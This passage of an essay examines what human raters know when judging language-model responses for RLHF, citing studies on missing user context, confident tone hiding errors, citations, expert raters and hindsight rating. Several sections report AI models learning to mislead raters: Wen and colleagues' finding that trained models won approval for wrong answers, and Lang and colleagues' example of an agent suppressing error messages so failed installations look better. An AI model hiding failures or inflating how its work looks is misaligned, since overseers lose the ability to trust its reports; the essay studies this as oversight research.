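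The formula can also be used to defend third-person rating. A model that receives only the prompt has no information about who is asking either, so the developer needs to know which response would be best across everyone who might send that prompt. A rater could judge this without knowing anything about a particular user, but would need to know roughly who asks such questions and how much is at stake for each of them. Raters learn very little about either by reading prompts one at a time. The best response may also be to ask how old the patient is, but a rater can choose that response only if a model has written it.

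Pitis and colleagues also prove that a reward model's error on a pair of responses is at most the sum of its error in guessing the context and its error in judging the responses in a given context. Expertise mostly helps with judging the responses. A doctor who reads "How do I bring down a fever?" knows far more about fevers than most raters, but little more about who is asking.

Prompts that leave this much open are common in the test sets that developers use to compare models. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label 3,580 prompts from five such sets. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, and a prompt could have more than one label. They also asked three language models whether each prompt needed further context, and all three answered yes for 1,881 prompts, a little over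 half. This second count is more useful here because an open-ended question doesn't always require knowledge of the asker. Both counts depend on the judgment of models.

A response written for nobody in particular can still suit some people better than others. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's default answers were to different kinds of user. Gemini rated them most relevant to young and middle-aged adults, people on middle to high incomes and people from Western cultures. Human raters agreed with Gemini moderately about age (a correlation of 0.65) but only weakly about income (0.28).

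### Giving raters the missing context

If raters choose badly because they don't know who is asking, telling them should change their choices. Malaviya and colleagues tested this by writing the context as follow-up questions with answers. For someone making a pumpkin pie for the first time, for example, the questions covered dietary restrictions, the number of servings and the time available. In one condition neither the raters nor the models received the context, in another only the raters did, and in the third the models also received it before writing their responses. Three people judged each comparison in each condition, for 100 prompts and three pairs of models, which gave 2,700 human ratings. Language models also judged the responses.

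The results for GPT-4o against Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, in rounded percentages of comparisons won, were:

| Who saw the context | Human raters: GPT-4o / Gemini / tie | LLM judges: GPT-4o / Gemini / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 / 49 / 11 | 39 / 53 / 8 |
| Raters only | 41 / 51 / 9 | 54 / 46 / 0 |
| Raters and models | 53 / 33 / 14 | 68 / 32 / 0 |

Once they knew the context, the LLM judges reversed their verdict on the same responses, but the human raters hardly changed theirs. The human raters favoured GPT-4o only when both models had written for the particular user, so their reversal may show that GPT-4o was better at using the context, not that they had misjudged the earlier responses. Two generic answers may also fail to meet a particular person's needs in much the same way. When Malaviya and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ties among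 human raters rose from 4% to 18% once the raters, but not the models, saw the context.

Human raters agreed more when they saw the context, by about 3 to 9 percentage points, but the rise was statistically significant for only one pair of models, and only when the models had the context too. Agreement here means the average share of the three raters who gave the most popular answer. Three people choosing at random among the first response, the second and a tie would score about 63%, and the human raters never scored above 77%. Raters who saw the context also had to mark which of the user's requirements each response met before they chose between the responses. This checklist could have raised agreement by itself, and it may help explain why these raters gave fewer reasons about style and tone.

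Context can matter much more in examples designed to depend on it. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples in pairs, so that the better response in one context was the worse one in the other. In one pair, a student wants an essay about why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better response covers vitamins and the history of the topping if the essay is for a nutrition class, and sales if it is for a business competition. In a small check, people who saw the context chose the intended response in 95% to 97% of the examples. Pitis and colleagues made the examples clear-cut on purpose, so the result shows that people can follow a stated need, but not how often a need reverses the choice in ordinary use.

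For medical and financial advice, the missing facts may be the ones that make an answer dangerous. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also asked people with experience in healthcare or financial advising to invent clients, some more vulnerable than others because of, for example, debt, isolation or chronic illness. An LLM judge scored the safety of each response on a seven-point scale, with and without the client's profile. Without a profile, the responses scored about 5, or "safe". With the profile, the same responses scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for the most vulnerable clients and 5 to 6 for the least vulnerable.

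Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the judge's scores against human ratings on a large scale, so the size of the drop is uncertain. They then added up to five facts about the client to the prompt, choosing either the facts users said they would be most likely to mention or the facts professionals considered most relevant. Neither version fully closed the gap, so ratings based on a fuller prompt would still overestimate how safe the advice was for some users.

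### Valuing on another's behalf

Doctors and parents often value things for other people. A doctor who has treated a man for ten years may know that he is allergic to penicillin, that he drives a lorry and that he stops taking any drug that makes him sleepy. When she prefers one treatment to another for him, she has his need in mind. Neither Dewey's account nor Menger's requires the person who judges to be the person in need.

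A rater may care about the user as much as the doctor cares about her patient, but the doctor's judgment is good because she knows him. She can also examine him and ask him questions. A rater can learn almost nothing of this kind about the user from a twenty-word prompt, let alone from the seven-word question about the fever.

The most direct comparison of first-person and third-person rating comes from a study of web search, *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013). Chouldechova and Mease collected 23,530 searches that paid assessors had made for their own reasons. They then showed assessors two sets of ten results for a search and asked which they would prefer "if you were the user issuing the query". Each search went to the person who had made it and to five strangers, and nobody was told whose search it was. In five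 experiments, they made one set by deliberately worsening the other.

The owners chose the better set more often than the strangers in all five experiments, though the difference was statistically significant in only three. The difference was small, at most about 0.05 on a scale from −1 (always choosing the worse set) to +1 (always choosing the better one), but even a small difference can affect how many raters are needed. When the worse set came from dropping a word from a long search, such as "Mastercard" from "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty", it took 24 owners or 43 strangers to establish which set was better. In another experiment, it took as many owners as strangers.

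"Better" here meant closer to Google's own ranking, which the owners might have remembered. Chouldechova and Mease reduced this problem in one experiment by replacing nine of the ten original results in both sets, and the owners still did better. They also cite an earlier study by Voorhees, who found that search systems compared similarly whether the topic's author or somebody else judged the results. The two findings are compatible, because strangers may make more mistakes about individual searches but still pick the better system on average.

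Conversations may be harder for outsiders to judge than search results. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, had people chat with a language model and rate the conversation from 1 to 5, then asked outsiders to rate it as if they had been the user. The two sets of preference scores had a correlation of only 0.14 for 50 conversations about emotional experiences, which was not statistically significant, and 0.35 for 46 conversations about general knowledge. One user who was excited about moving out west gave the conversation a 1, while three outsiders gave it an average of 3.67. The outsiders also agreed poorly with one another, so some of the gap between them and the users is probably noise.

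Sharing a background with the user helps a little. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared readers' labels for the emotions in a post with the author's own labels. When the emotions were grouped into broad categories, readers demographically similar to the author typically identified 60% of the author's emotions, compared with 56% for other readers.

Knowing the person well is not always enough, because the need also depends on the situation. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes someone who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. They should have the hand-poured coffee if their wristband has enough credit for it, but coffee from the self-serve urn if that is all they can afford. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was given both the preference and the limited credit, and told the user to skip the urn and get coffee later at another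 shop. Two people who read 200 such pairs of situations agreed more than 99% of the time on whether the user's usual preference should guide the answer.

So a stranger who knows the one relevant fact may judge better than a friend who doesn't. This supports the view that people can value on another's behalf, and it suggests that raters sometimes need only one more sentence of context than they now get. But someone has to know what that sentence should include. In the fever example, they have to know that the patient's age matters.

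### When users rate for themselves

Users who rate answers to their own questions usually know who is ill, what they can afford and what they have already tried. They can still be wrong about what they need. The parent of the newborn wants the temperature to come down, but the baby needs a doctor to find out why it is high. If she chooses Response A because it answers the question she asked, she has misjudged what the baby needs, even though she knows what she wants.

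*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) makes a similar point about following a user's instructions. The user may not know everything important in the situation, or all the ways a model could respond. The paper treats preferences as based on a person's current understanding of the options, and the parent's doesn't yet include the danger of infection.

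Someone else can be entitled to say what a person needs, because a need is always a need for something. The parent wants a healthy baby, and whether she needs a doctor for that depends on facts about infections. She has authority over her aims, but she can be wrong about how to achieve them. Choosing Response B on her behalf therefore takes her aim seriously, even though it goes against what she asked for.

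This answer works less well when a person's aims conflict. Suppose a student asks for an essay that is due tomorrow. One response writes it for her, and the other helps her plan it so she can write it herself. She wants to hand something in, but she also took the course to learn to write. A rater who prefers the second response as what she "really" needs has decided which of her aims should take priority. She might agree with that decision in the first week of term but disagree the night before the deadline.

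A user's needs also change from one task to the next, so a rating that was right once may be a poor guide to what the user needs later. In an example from *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a researcher wants a paper to stress classical methods when working with one colleague and computational methods when working with another. Kim and colleagues gave ten language models records of eight earlier conversations with simulated users like this one and asked them to infer what the user would want in a new task. On average, less than half of what any model inferred was correct, and every model missed more than a third of what the user wanted.

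People who have already been through a situation may understand the need better than either a stranger or someone facing it for the first time. Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about what should matter in answering difficult prompts, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants then compared the values from these interviews and said which were wiser for that situation. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had designated the women as experts. However, participants judged which values seemed wiser without seeing what happened to anyone who took the advice.

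## Knowledge of whether the response serves the need

A rater may know that a nurse is asking how to bring down an adult's fever and still not know whether the dose of paracetamol in the response is right. A sound valuation requires knowing both what the user needs and whether the response serves that need. The rater must be able to tell whether a factual answer is true, whether code runs and does what the user wanted, and whether following advice would work.

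Some responses are easier to check than others. Anyone with a search engine can find out in a minute who won Euro 2024. Testing a function takes longer, and a long mathematical proof may be too hard for anyone a developer could hire to check. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that raters may not see everything a model did, or may see all of it but lack the skill to judge it.

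Raters who can't check a response can still go by signs of quality, such as a confident tone, length, a tidy layout or a list of sources. This is often sensible. Most people choose a plumber without being able to judge the plumbing, and someone who talks confidently about the work usually has experience doing it. But a language model can write just as confidently whether it is right or wrong, so its tone is a much poorer guide.

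### Confidence and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how the tone of a response affects the errors people find in it. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions about style. One instruction asked for cautious, uncertain answers and another for authoritative, persuasive ones. Crowdworkers then marked whether each response contained certain errors, including factual ones, which they were to check on Wikipedia or Google. The three authors carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves. Leaving out refusals, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of the responses:

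| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the authors found the most. They reported errors at more than half the authors' rate in the cautious responses, but at less than a tenth of the authors' rate in the assertive ones.

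Hosking and colleagues knew what they were testing, and they checked only about 60 responses for each instruction, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% in their own column could be chance. The gap between the columns is too wide to be chance, but it may reflect haste as much as ignorance. Crowdworkers were paid 60 pence per pair of responses, and median pay came to over £13 an hour, so a typical crowdworker spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error.

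A separate group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the responses from 1 to 5. These scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a response seemed, though better responses may sound more assertive. In an earlier experiment with 900 responses, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did. One group had marked the errors, and another had given the scores without being told to look for errors. The second group may have missed the errors, or noticed them and not minded. The scores would reflect how much accuracy mattered to them only if they noticed the errors.

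A checklist can help with this. The crowdworkers who looked for particular errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who had no list. But a list doesn't ensure that people judge each item separately. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97% of the time, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression that influences all their judgements of a response.

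### Citations that don't support the claim

Since 2023, many chatbots have become able to search the web and cite what they find. Citations should help raters check answers by following the links. Users who rate answers to their own questions also know what they need, so they mainly lack knowledge of whether the answer is right.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from such users between March and May 2025, on a part of Arena where all the models could search the web. They added terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for features on which the two responses differed, such as length. For about 800 conversations, a language model read the cited pages and labelled whether each one supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim next to its citation.

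Responses with more supporting citations tended to win (coefficient 0.29), and so did responses with more irrelevant citations (0.27). With everything else equal, a lead of one normalised unit on either measure would raise a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

These are correlations, and they depend on a language model's labels. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were about a related topic, or supported a slightly different claim from the one in the response, so users may have found them useful. Users also didn't treat all sources alike. Responses that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, and in one example the losing response cited it for sports news while the winning one cited a news site with more recent information. Users may have looked at the names of sources without reading the pages, but the votes don't show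 who opened the links.

Longer responses also won more often, with a coefficient of 0.334, but the coefficient fell to 0.156 when users wanted to look up a fact. Users seem to have had some sense of when a longer answer was useful. Preferring a longer response is therefore not always a mistake, but a user seems to gain nothing from a citation unrelated to the claim.

A site could use the labelling procedure to mark unsupported citations before people vote, so that they would not have to open seven links to compare two answers. Raters would depend on the language model to read the pages correctly, but they could check any mark that surprised them.

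### An error that 30% of raters notice

Suppose a user asks how to make chilli in a slow cooker from dried kidney beans. Response A tells the user in two plain sentences to soak the beans and then boil them hard for at least ten minutes before slow cooking, because they contain a toxin that a slow cooker may not destroy. Response B is an attractive recipe with headings, timings and a tip about smoked paprika, but it puts the soaked beans into the slow cooker without boiling them first.

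If 30% of raters notice the error and choose Response A, and everyone else chooses Response B, then B wins 70% of the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a difference in score:

$$r(B) - r(A) = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The reward model therefore learns to score B, the recipe that could make people ill, 0.85 higher than A, the safe one. Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same kind of raters would only make the estimate of 0.85 more precise. If half the raters noticed the error, the two responses would get the same score, and if 60% did, B would score about 0.41 lower than A.

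The minority's votes can still affect the scores. Suppose both responses are equally polished and only one has the error. The 30% who notice choose the safe recipe, and the other 70% split evenly, so the safe recipe wins 65% of the time and scores about 0.62 higher. A reward model trained on many pairs like this could learn to penalise the error. The danger is greatest where polish is a poor guide to accuracy, for instance because a model can easily produce headings but doesn't reliably give correct information about the toxin.

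Like Ben with the landlord letter, some raters who chose B may have been wrong about what would work. Others, like Anna, may simply have liked how B looked.

### What happens after training

Training on ratings can make errors harder to notice, because it favours whatever raters approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested small language models before and after this kind of training, without instructing them to mislead anyone. People judged whether the models had answered questions about a long text correctly and whether their programs worked. The trained models were hardly more often correct, but people approved more of their outputs, including more of the wrong ones.

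These raters had several advantages over ordinary crowdworkers. Wen and colleagues recruited experienced readers for the texts and students with programming experience for the code, paid them more for correct judgments, and let the programmers run the code on their own test cases. The raters still could not judge correctness reliably within the time limits of three minutes per question and ten per program.

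More time would probably have helped. The texts ran to several thousand words, which few people can read in three minutes, and the correct answers came from people who had no time limit. So the experiment doesn't show that people are unable to find the errors. For the programs, the training also used two simple tests in place of human ratings, because too few ratings were available. But the experiment does undermine the idea that surface signs of quality stay as reliable as they were before training. A sign may accompany quality at first, but a model can then learn to produce the sign without the quality.

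### Lay and expert raters

A developer can also hire people who know the subject, as NVIDIA did for its science and code prompts. Recent comparisons of lay and expert raters in health show the benefits and limits of using experts.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kinds of questions patients ask. The laypeople rated all three models favourably, with little difference between them. They found the ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete harder to understand. They had more trust in the Gemini answers that physicians considered more accurate.

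The raters were few and mostly young, so these links may not hold elsewhere. The laypeople's uniform approval may also have been partly deserved, because less than 1% of each model's answers contained invented facts. But the laypeople could not have known this from the answers, and they might have approved just as much if one of the models had been worse.

*What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares lay and expert ratings of emotional support from language models on three factors, which it calls Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Two experts agreed well on Soothe (a kappa of 0.80) and Reframe (0.69), but less on Endorse (0.40). Agreement among laypeople on the same factors was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08, measured with a related statistic that is not directly comparable. Average lay scores agreed moderately with average expert scores (0.41 to 0.53), so the lay ratings contained some of what the experts saw,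 along with a good deal of noise. Because the experts agreed less on Endorse, a developer who hired only one of them would get Endorse ratings that partly reflected that person's opinion.

Expertise is also narrow, so an oncologist who rates an answer about tenancy law is a layperson. Even in their own field, physicians may be poor judges of whether a patient will understand an answer. The study design in *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) has physicians rate accuracy, precision and style, and patients rate trust, comprehension and emotional tone. Patients are the right people to ask whether they understood an answer. Their trust is also useful to know about, but it isn't evidence that the answer is trustworthy.

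An expert's knowledge is of little use to a developer who records only which response won. For *Cancer-Myth* (2025), three cancer specialists scored each response from 1 to 5 and also scored 648 paragraphs of advice individually. When they gave a paragraph a low score, they could choose a label for the kind of harm or write a comment. This takes much longer than choosing a winner, but it lets a developer distinguish a response with one dangerous paragraph from one that is mediocre throughout.

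### Written criteria and help from AI

Experts agree more when the question is narrow and the answer is visible in the text. For *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two clinicians read 95 simulated emergency consultations and judged whether the model had given in to the patient. Their agreement was close to perfect (kappa 0.936), and a panel of three LLM judges agreed with each clinician about as well. Clinicians and models could both answer this question from the conversation alone, but judging whether a treatment is right requires facts outside the text.

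The same panel did worse on a less clear-cut category. One clinician labelled 5.3% of the conversations as avoidance and the other 10.5%, but the panel never used the label. The studies that *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews found similarly uneven results. In one, the best of five LLM judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. *AI Consilium* concludes that researchers should check an LLM judge against physicians separately on each criterion. Otherwise, strong results on one criterion can hide poor results on another.

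A language model can also help a human rater without replacing them, by writing a critique of each response. For the chilli recipe, the model might write that Response B never boils the beans and that undercooked kidney beans are toxic. A rater who would never have thought of this can confirm it with one search, so the share of raters who notice the error could rise from 30% to well over half.

This works because checking the critique is easier than working out whether anything is wrong with the recipe. It works less well when the rater can't check the critique, and may judge it by how convincing it sounds. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Si and others, which found that people can rely too much on a model's explanations when these are convincing but wrong. If raters accept every critique, the dataset records the critic's judgments as if they were the raters' own.

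### What raters can't see

Agents are models that act by searching the web, editing files or running commands. Raters don't see much of this work, and may see only the final report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes mathematically what a model learns from training on ratings in this situation.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software. The rater sees a log of the commands' output. If an installation fails, an error message appears in the log, unless the assistant has suppressed such messages. So if the log doesn't mention the software, the assistant may never have tried to install it, or the installation may have failed and the assistant hid the error.

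Lang and colleagues assume that raters judge a log by what they believe happened. Write *G*(*s*) for the value of a course of events *s*, and *B*(*s* | *o*) for how likely the rater thinks it is after seeing the log *o*. The log then looks as good to the rater as the average value of the events that could have produced it:

$$G_{\text{seen}}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\; G(s)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that not trying to install the software is worth 0 and a failed installation is worth −5. One log contains an error message, so the rater knows that the installation failed and values it at −5. The other log contains nothing about the software. The rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant never tried to install it and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, which gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1. The rater therefore values the second log 4 points higher, and the Bradley-Terry formula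 gives a 98% chance that the rater will choose it. If the installation failed in both cases, the only real difference is that the second assistant hid the failure, and training will teach the model to hide failures too.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The trained model's behaviour makes raters overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best possible behaviour, and it looks better to them as a result. The term doesn't require the model to intend anything. They also describe an opposite problem, overjustification, in which a model gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating it. A doctoral student does this if he spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

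Lang and colleagues prove that these problems are unavoidable under certain conditions. They assume that a given course of events always produces the same log. If the behaviour that looks best to raters is not truly the best, and the truly best behaviour does not look best, then the behaviour that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof also assumes that raters weigh probabilities consistently and choose according to the formula, which real people don't do. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

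### What a developer could recover

If the developer knew what the rater believed, they could work out how much the rater dislikes failures, even from a misleading choice in favour of one. A 98% chance of choosing the silent log corresponds to a difference of 4 points. Call the value of a failed installation *v*. The rater thought there was a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so 0.2*v* − *v* = 4, and *v* = −5.

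This calculation assumes that a hidden failure is exactly as bad as a visible one. If the hidden failure's value is a separate unknown, *h*, the equation becomes 0.2*h* − *v* = 4, which has many solutions. Both values could be −5, or *v* could be −4 and *h* could be 0. A developer who adopted the second solution would train a model as if hiding a failure did no harm. Comparisons between other logs might rule out that solution.

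Lang and colleagues show in general what a developer who knows the raters' beliefs can learn from their ratings. The developer can work out the value of every course of events up to a constant, which doesn't matter, and an "ambiguity", which may. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the values that would leave every log looking exactly as good as before. Sometimes there are none, and the developer can recover the true values. In the software example there are some, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The developer can then learn only an average of the values of the two cases, even with unlimited ratings.

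In four small tests with a simulated rater, ordinary training never found the best behaviour. Training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, since the ratings left some ambiguity. They also show that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the developer's model of the raters' beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But nobody has a complete model of what a real rater believes about everything an agent might have done.

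Lang and Forré simplify the task by assuming that people think in terms of a few features rather than whole courses of events. A rater who misses the error in the chilli recipe believes the recipe is polished and safe. Suppose that, by this rater's standards, polish adds 1 point and an unsafe instruction subtracts 6. The rater then values the recipe at 1, but its true value by those standards is 1 − 6 = −5.

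If raters overlooked every unsafe instruction, their ratings would be compatible with any value for safety, including one that favoured danger. But suppose they also rate an equally polished recipe that serves chicken raw, and everyone notices the problem. They give this recipe −5, so the developer can infer that an unsafe instruction lowers the rating by 6 points and apply the same penalty to the chilli. Lang and Forré make this point with an example in which a rater misses a security hole in one computer program, which leaves the value of security holes undetermined. The rater then detects a hole in a second program, and the developer can use that rating to determine the value.

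On this approach, the raters who chose the chilli recipe made a sound valuation of a recipe they had imagined. Their ratings show how much they care about polish and safety. But the developer must learn from another source that the real recipe is unsafe and that the raters thought it was safe. Lang and Forré suggest that large general-purpose models might supply both kinds of information, but their work is theoretical and they call the proposal preliminary. The approach also assumes that raters had a belief about safety. It would misinterpret the choice of someone who picked the recipe for its headings and never thought about the beans.

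### What raters think a model can do

Raters may also have beliefs about what a model could do next. The standard theory of RLHF assumes that people who compare two clips of an agent judge only what happens in them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that people instead judge how far the agent departs from the best course. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step, and two clips each show two steps. In one clip the agent walks towards its goal, and in the other it walks away. It loses 2 points in both, but most people would prefer the first clip because the agent ends up closer to its goal.

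To judge where an agent is heading, people have to imagine what it will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly but much worse for one that sometimes swerves. A rater who overestimates the car's driving may therefore choose the cliff road and help train the car to take a route where it may drive off the cliff.

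Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect ratings. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the car crash favoured caution more than those who had seen it drive well (*p* = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only answers they were extremely confident in.

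For a simple kind of agent, they also prove a limit on the harm from a wrong belief. If the rater misjudges the value of an action by *δ*, the trained agent's expected total reward falls short of the best achievable by at most *δ*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With *γ* = 0.9, a misjudgment of 2 points could reduce that total by up to 20. In simulations with an agent that sometimes moved at random, accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. At the fourth, the agent did better when the rater assumed it made no random moves.

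Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limits and showing them its current behaviour as training proceeds. The same advice could apply to a language model that writes software. A rater comparing a plan to rewrite a whole program with a plan to change one line has to consider whether the model could carry out the rewrite. Most raters see only a few of a model's answers at a time, so they have little basis for judging this. Giving them a record of how often the model completes such rewrites would be cheap compared with hiring experts.

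### When models know more than the experts

Hiring better experts stops working once a model outperforms the best of them. People may still be able to check the model's work, because checking work is often easier than producing it. A mathematician who could never have found a proof may be able to follow it line by line, and a program can test code that no programmer on the project could have written. But someone has to write tests that cover the cases that matter.

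When nobody can check the result, a disagreement between a model and an expert is hard to interpret. When the LLM judges in *SycoEval-EM* found no avoidance at all, a reader would naturally blame the judges, because clinicians are the accepted standard. If the judges were known to be better than clinicians at this task, the same gap might mean that the clinicians were mistaken, yet the agreement figures would be identical. *AI Consilium* recommends checking LLM judges against physicians, which works only while physicians are the better judges.

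Developers could ask people to rate only what they can judge correctly and rely on the model to apply the same standards to harder cases. Lang and Forré mention this approach, known as easy-to-hard generalization. But nobody can directly confirm that the model has applied those standards to the hard cases. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the model about what they can't see, though they note that nobody yet knows how to ensure the answers reflect what the model has learned.

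People would still know some things better than the model's best critics do. A patient can say whether she understood an explanation of her treatment, and how much pain she would accept for a better chance of recovery, even if no physician could judge the treatment itself. Her answers can be sound valuations of the explanation and the trade-off, but a developer who took them as approval of the treatment would misread them, as with Chloe's rating of the landlord letter. To judge the treatment, people might have to rely on its results, as doctors once did with quinine, and a rater comparing two answers on a screen doesn't see any results.

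## Knowledge of the consequences

Most ratings are given seconds or minutes after reading, so they rest on a guess about what will happen when somebody acts on the response. In Dewey's terms, they are untested hypotheses. For example, a paid rater who compares two letters asking a landlord to mend a roof never learns whether the landlord mended it, and a ChatGPT user who gives a recipe a thumbs-up usually does so before cooking it.

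A hypothesis can be good even if it hasn't been tested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Dewey's theory, people don't have to rely on random trial and error, because they can project from what they have already tried to similar cases. A cook who has made a hundred stews can tell from a recipe that a new one will be too salty, but she learned this by eating the earlier stews. Someone who spends a year comparing recipes on a screen gets plenty of practice at rating but never finds out which ratings were right.

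### What a person would want if they knew more

Some philosophers and economists hold that what is good for a person depends on what they would prefer if they knew the facts. In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are those people show in their behaviour, and they may rest on mistakes. True preferences are those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted social policy to follow true preferences, excluding antisocial ones such as malice.

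The philosopher Richard Brandt turned the idea into a test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). To test a desire, a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, without pressure from anyone else, and sees whether the desire persists. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose a man wants to be a surgeon only because he imagines it would delight his parents. If he dwells often enough on the fact that they don't care what he does, the wish may fade, in which case Brandt would call it irrational.

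Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk to settle his stomach. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his own body and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

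If Lonnie asked a chatbot what to drink and it suggested milk, he would probably give it a thumbs-up. The rating would express his preference accurately, but it would conflict with his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew he was dehydrated. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) notes that misinformed preferences are one reason critics doubt that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off. This criticism is compatible with informed-preference theories, which base a person's good on what that person would want if informed.

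### Can anyone be informed enough?

Critics object that nobody could take in all the facts. David Sobel's "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) argues that a person comparing two lives would need to know what each is like from the inside, but that one mind can't hold some of these experiences together. For example, part of the experience of living in an Amish community may be not knowing what other lives are possible. Someone who had already sampled those other lives could not have that experience, and having it first might change how someone sees the other lives.

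Defenders can reply that few choices require comparing whole lives. Lonnie needs to know only that he is dehydrated and that milk will make it worse. This reply works well for many ratings. The choice between two chilli recipes depends on whether undercooked kidney beans are toxic, and learning more about beans would not change it. The reply works less well when a user asks whether to leave her husband, because nobody can list in advance the facts that would settle the question.

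Another objection is that the informed person may be too unlike the actual one. Someone who knows how every detective novel ends has no use for detective novels, but that doesn't make them worthless to everyone else. Railton's version of the theory avoids this problem because it is based on what the informed person would want the uninformed one to want. Lonnie-Plus, the informed version of Lonnie in Railton's example, could know who the murderer is and still want Lonnie to want to read the book.

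Sobel answers that the informed self might see the ordinary self the way most of us would see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and might think such a life not worth continuing. A defender of the theory could require the informed self to keep the ordinary self's concerns, or could limit its extra knowledge to what bears on the choice. But then somebody has to decide which concerns to keep and which facts are relevant, and the theory provides no method for doing so.

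Developers can use the modest form of the theory without settling this dispute. Often one or two facts would change a rating, and those facts become known later. For example, after Lonnie has drunk the milk, he knows much of what Lonnie-Plus knew.

### Rating again after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), compared ratings from before and after people learn the outcome. In their main setting, a shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see all the products' features, but the shopper can't.

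Their argument resembles the one about hidden failures in the last section, except that the rater is now uncertain about the future. Write *U*(*s*) for the value to the shopper of a purchase if *s* turns out to be true, for example if the television does have 8K. Leaving out the shopper's later decisions, the values before and after the outcome are

$$V_{\text{before}} = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{after}} = \sum_s P(s)\,U(s)$$

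Here *b*(*s*) is how likely the shopper thinks *s* is after the conversation, and *P*(*s*) is how likely *s* is according to a source independent of the conversation. The chatbot can raise *b* by saying that the television has 8K, but nothing it says to the shopper changes *P*.

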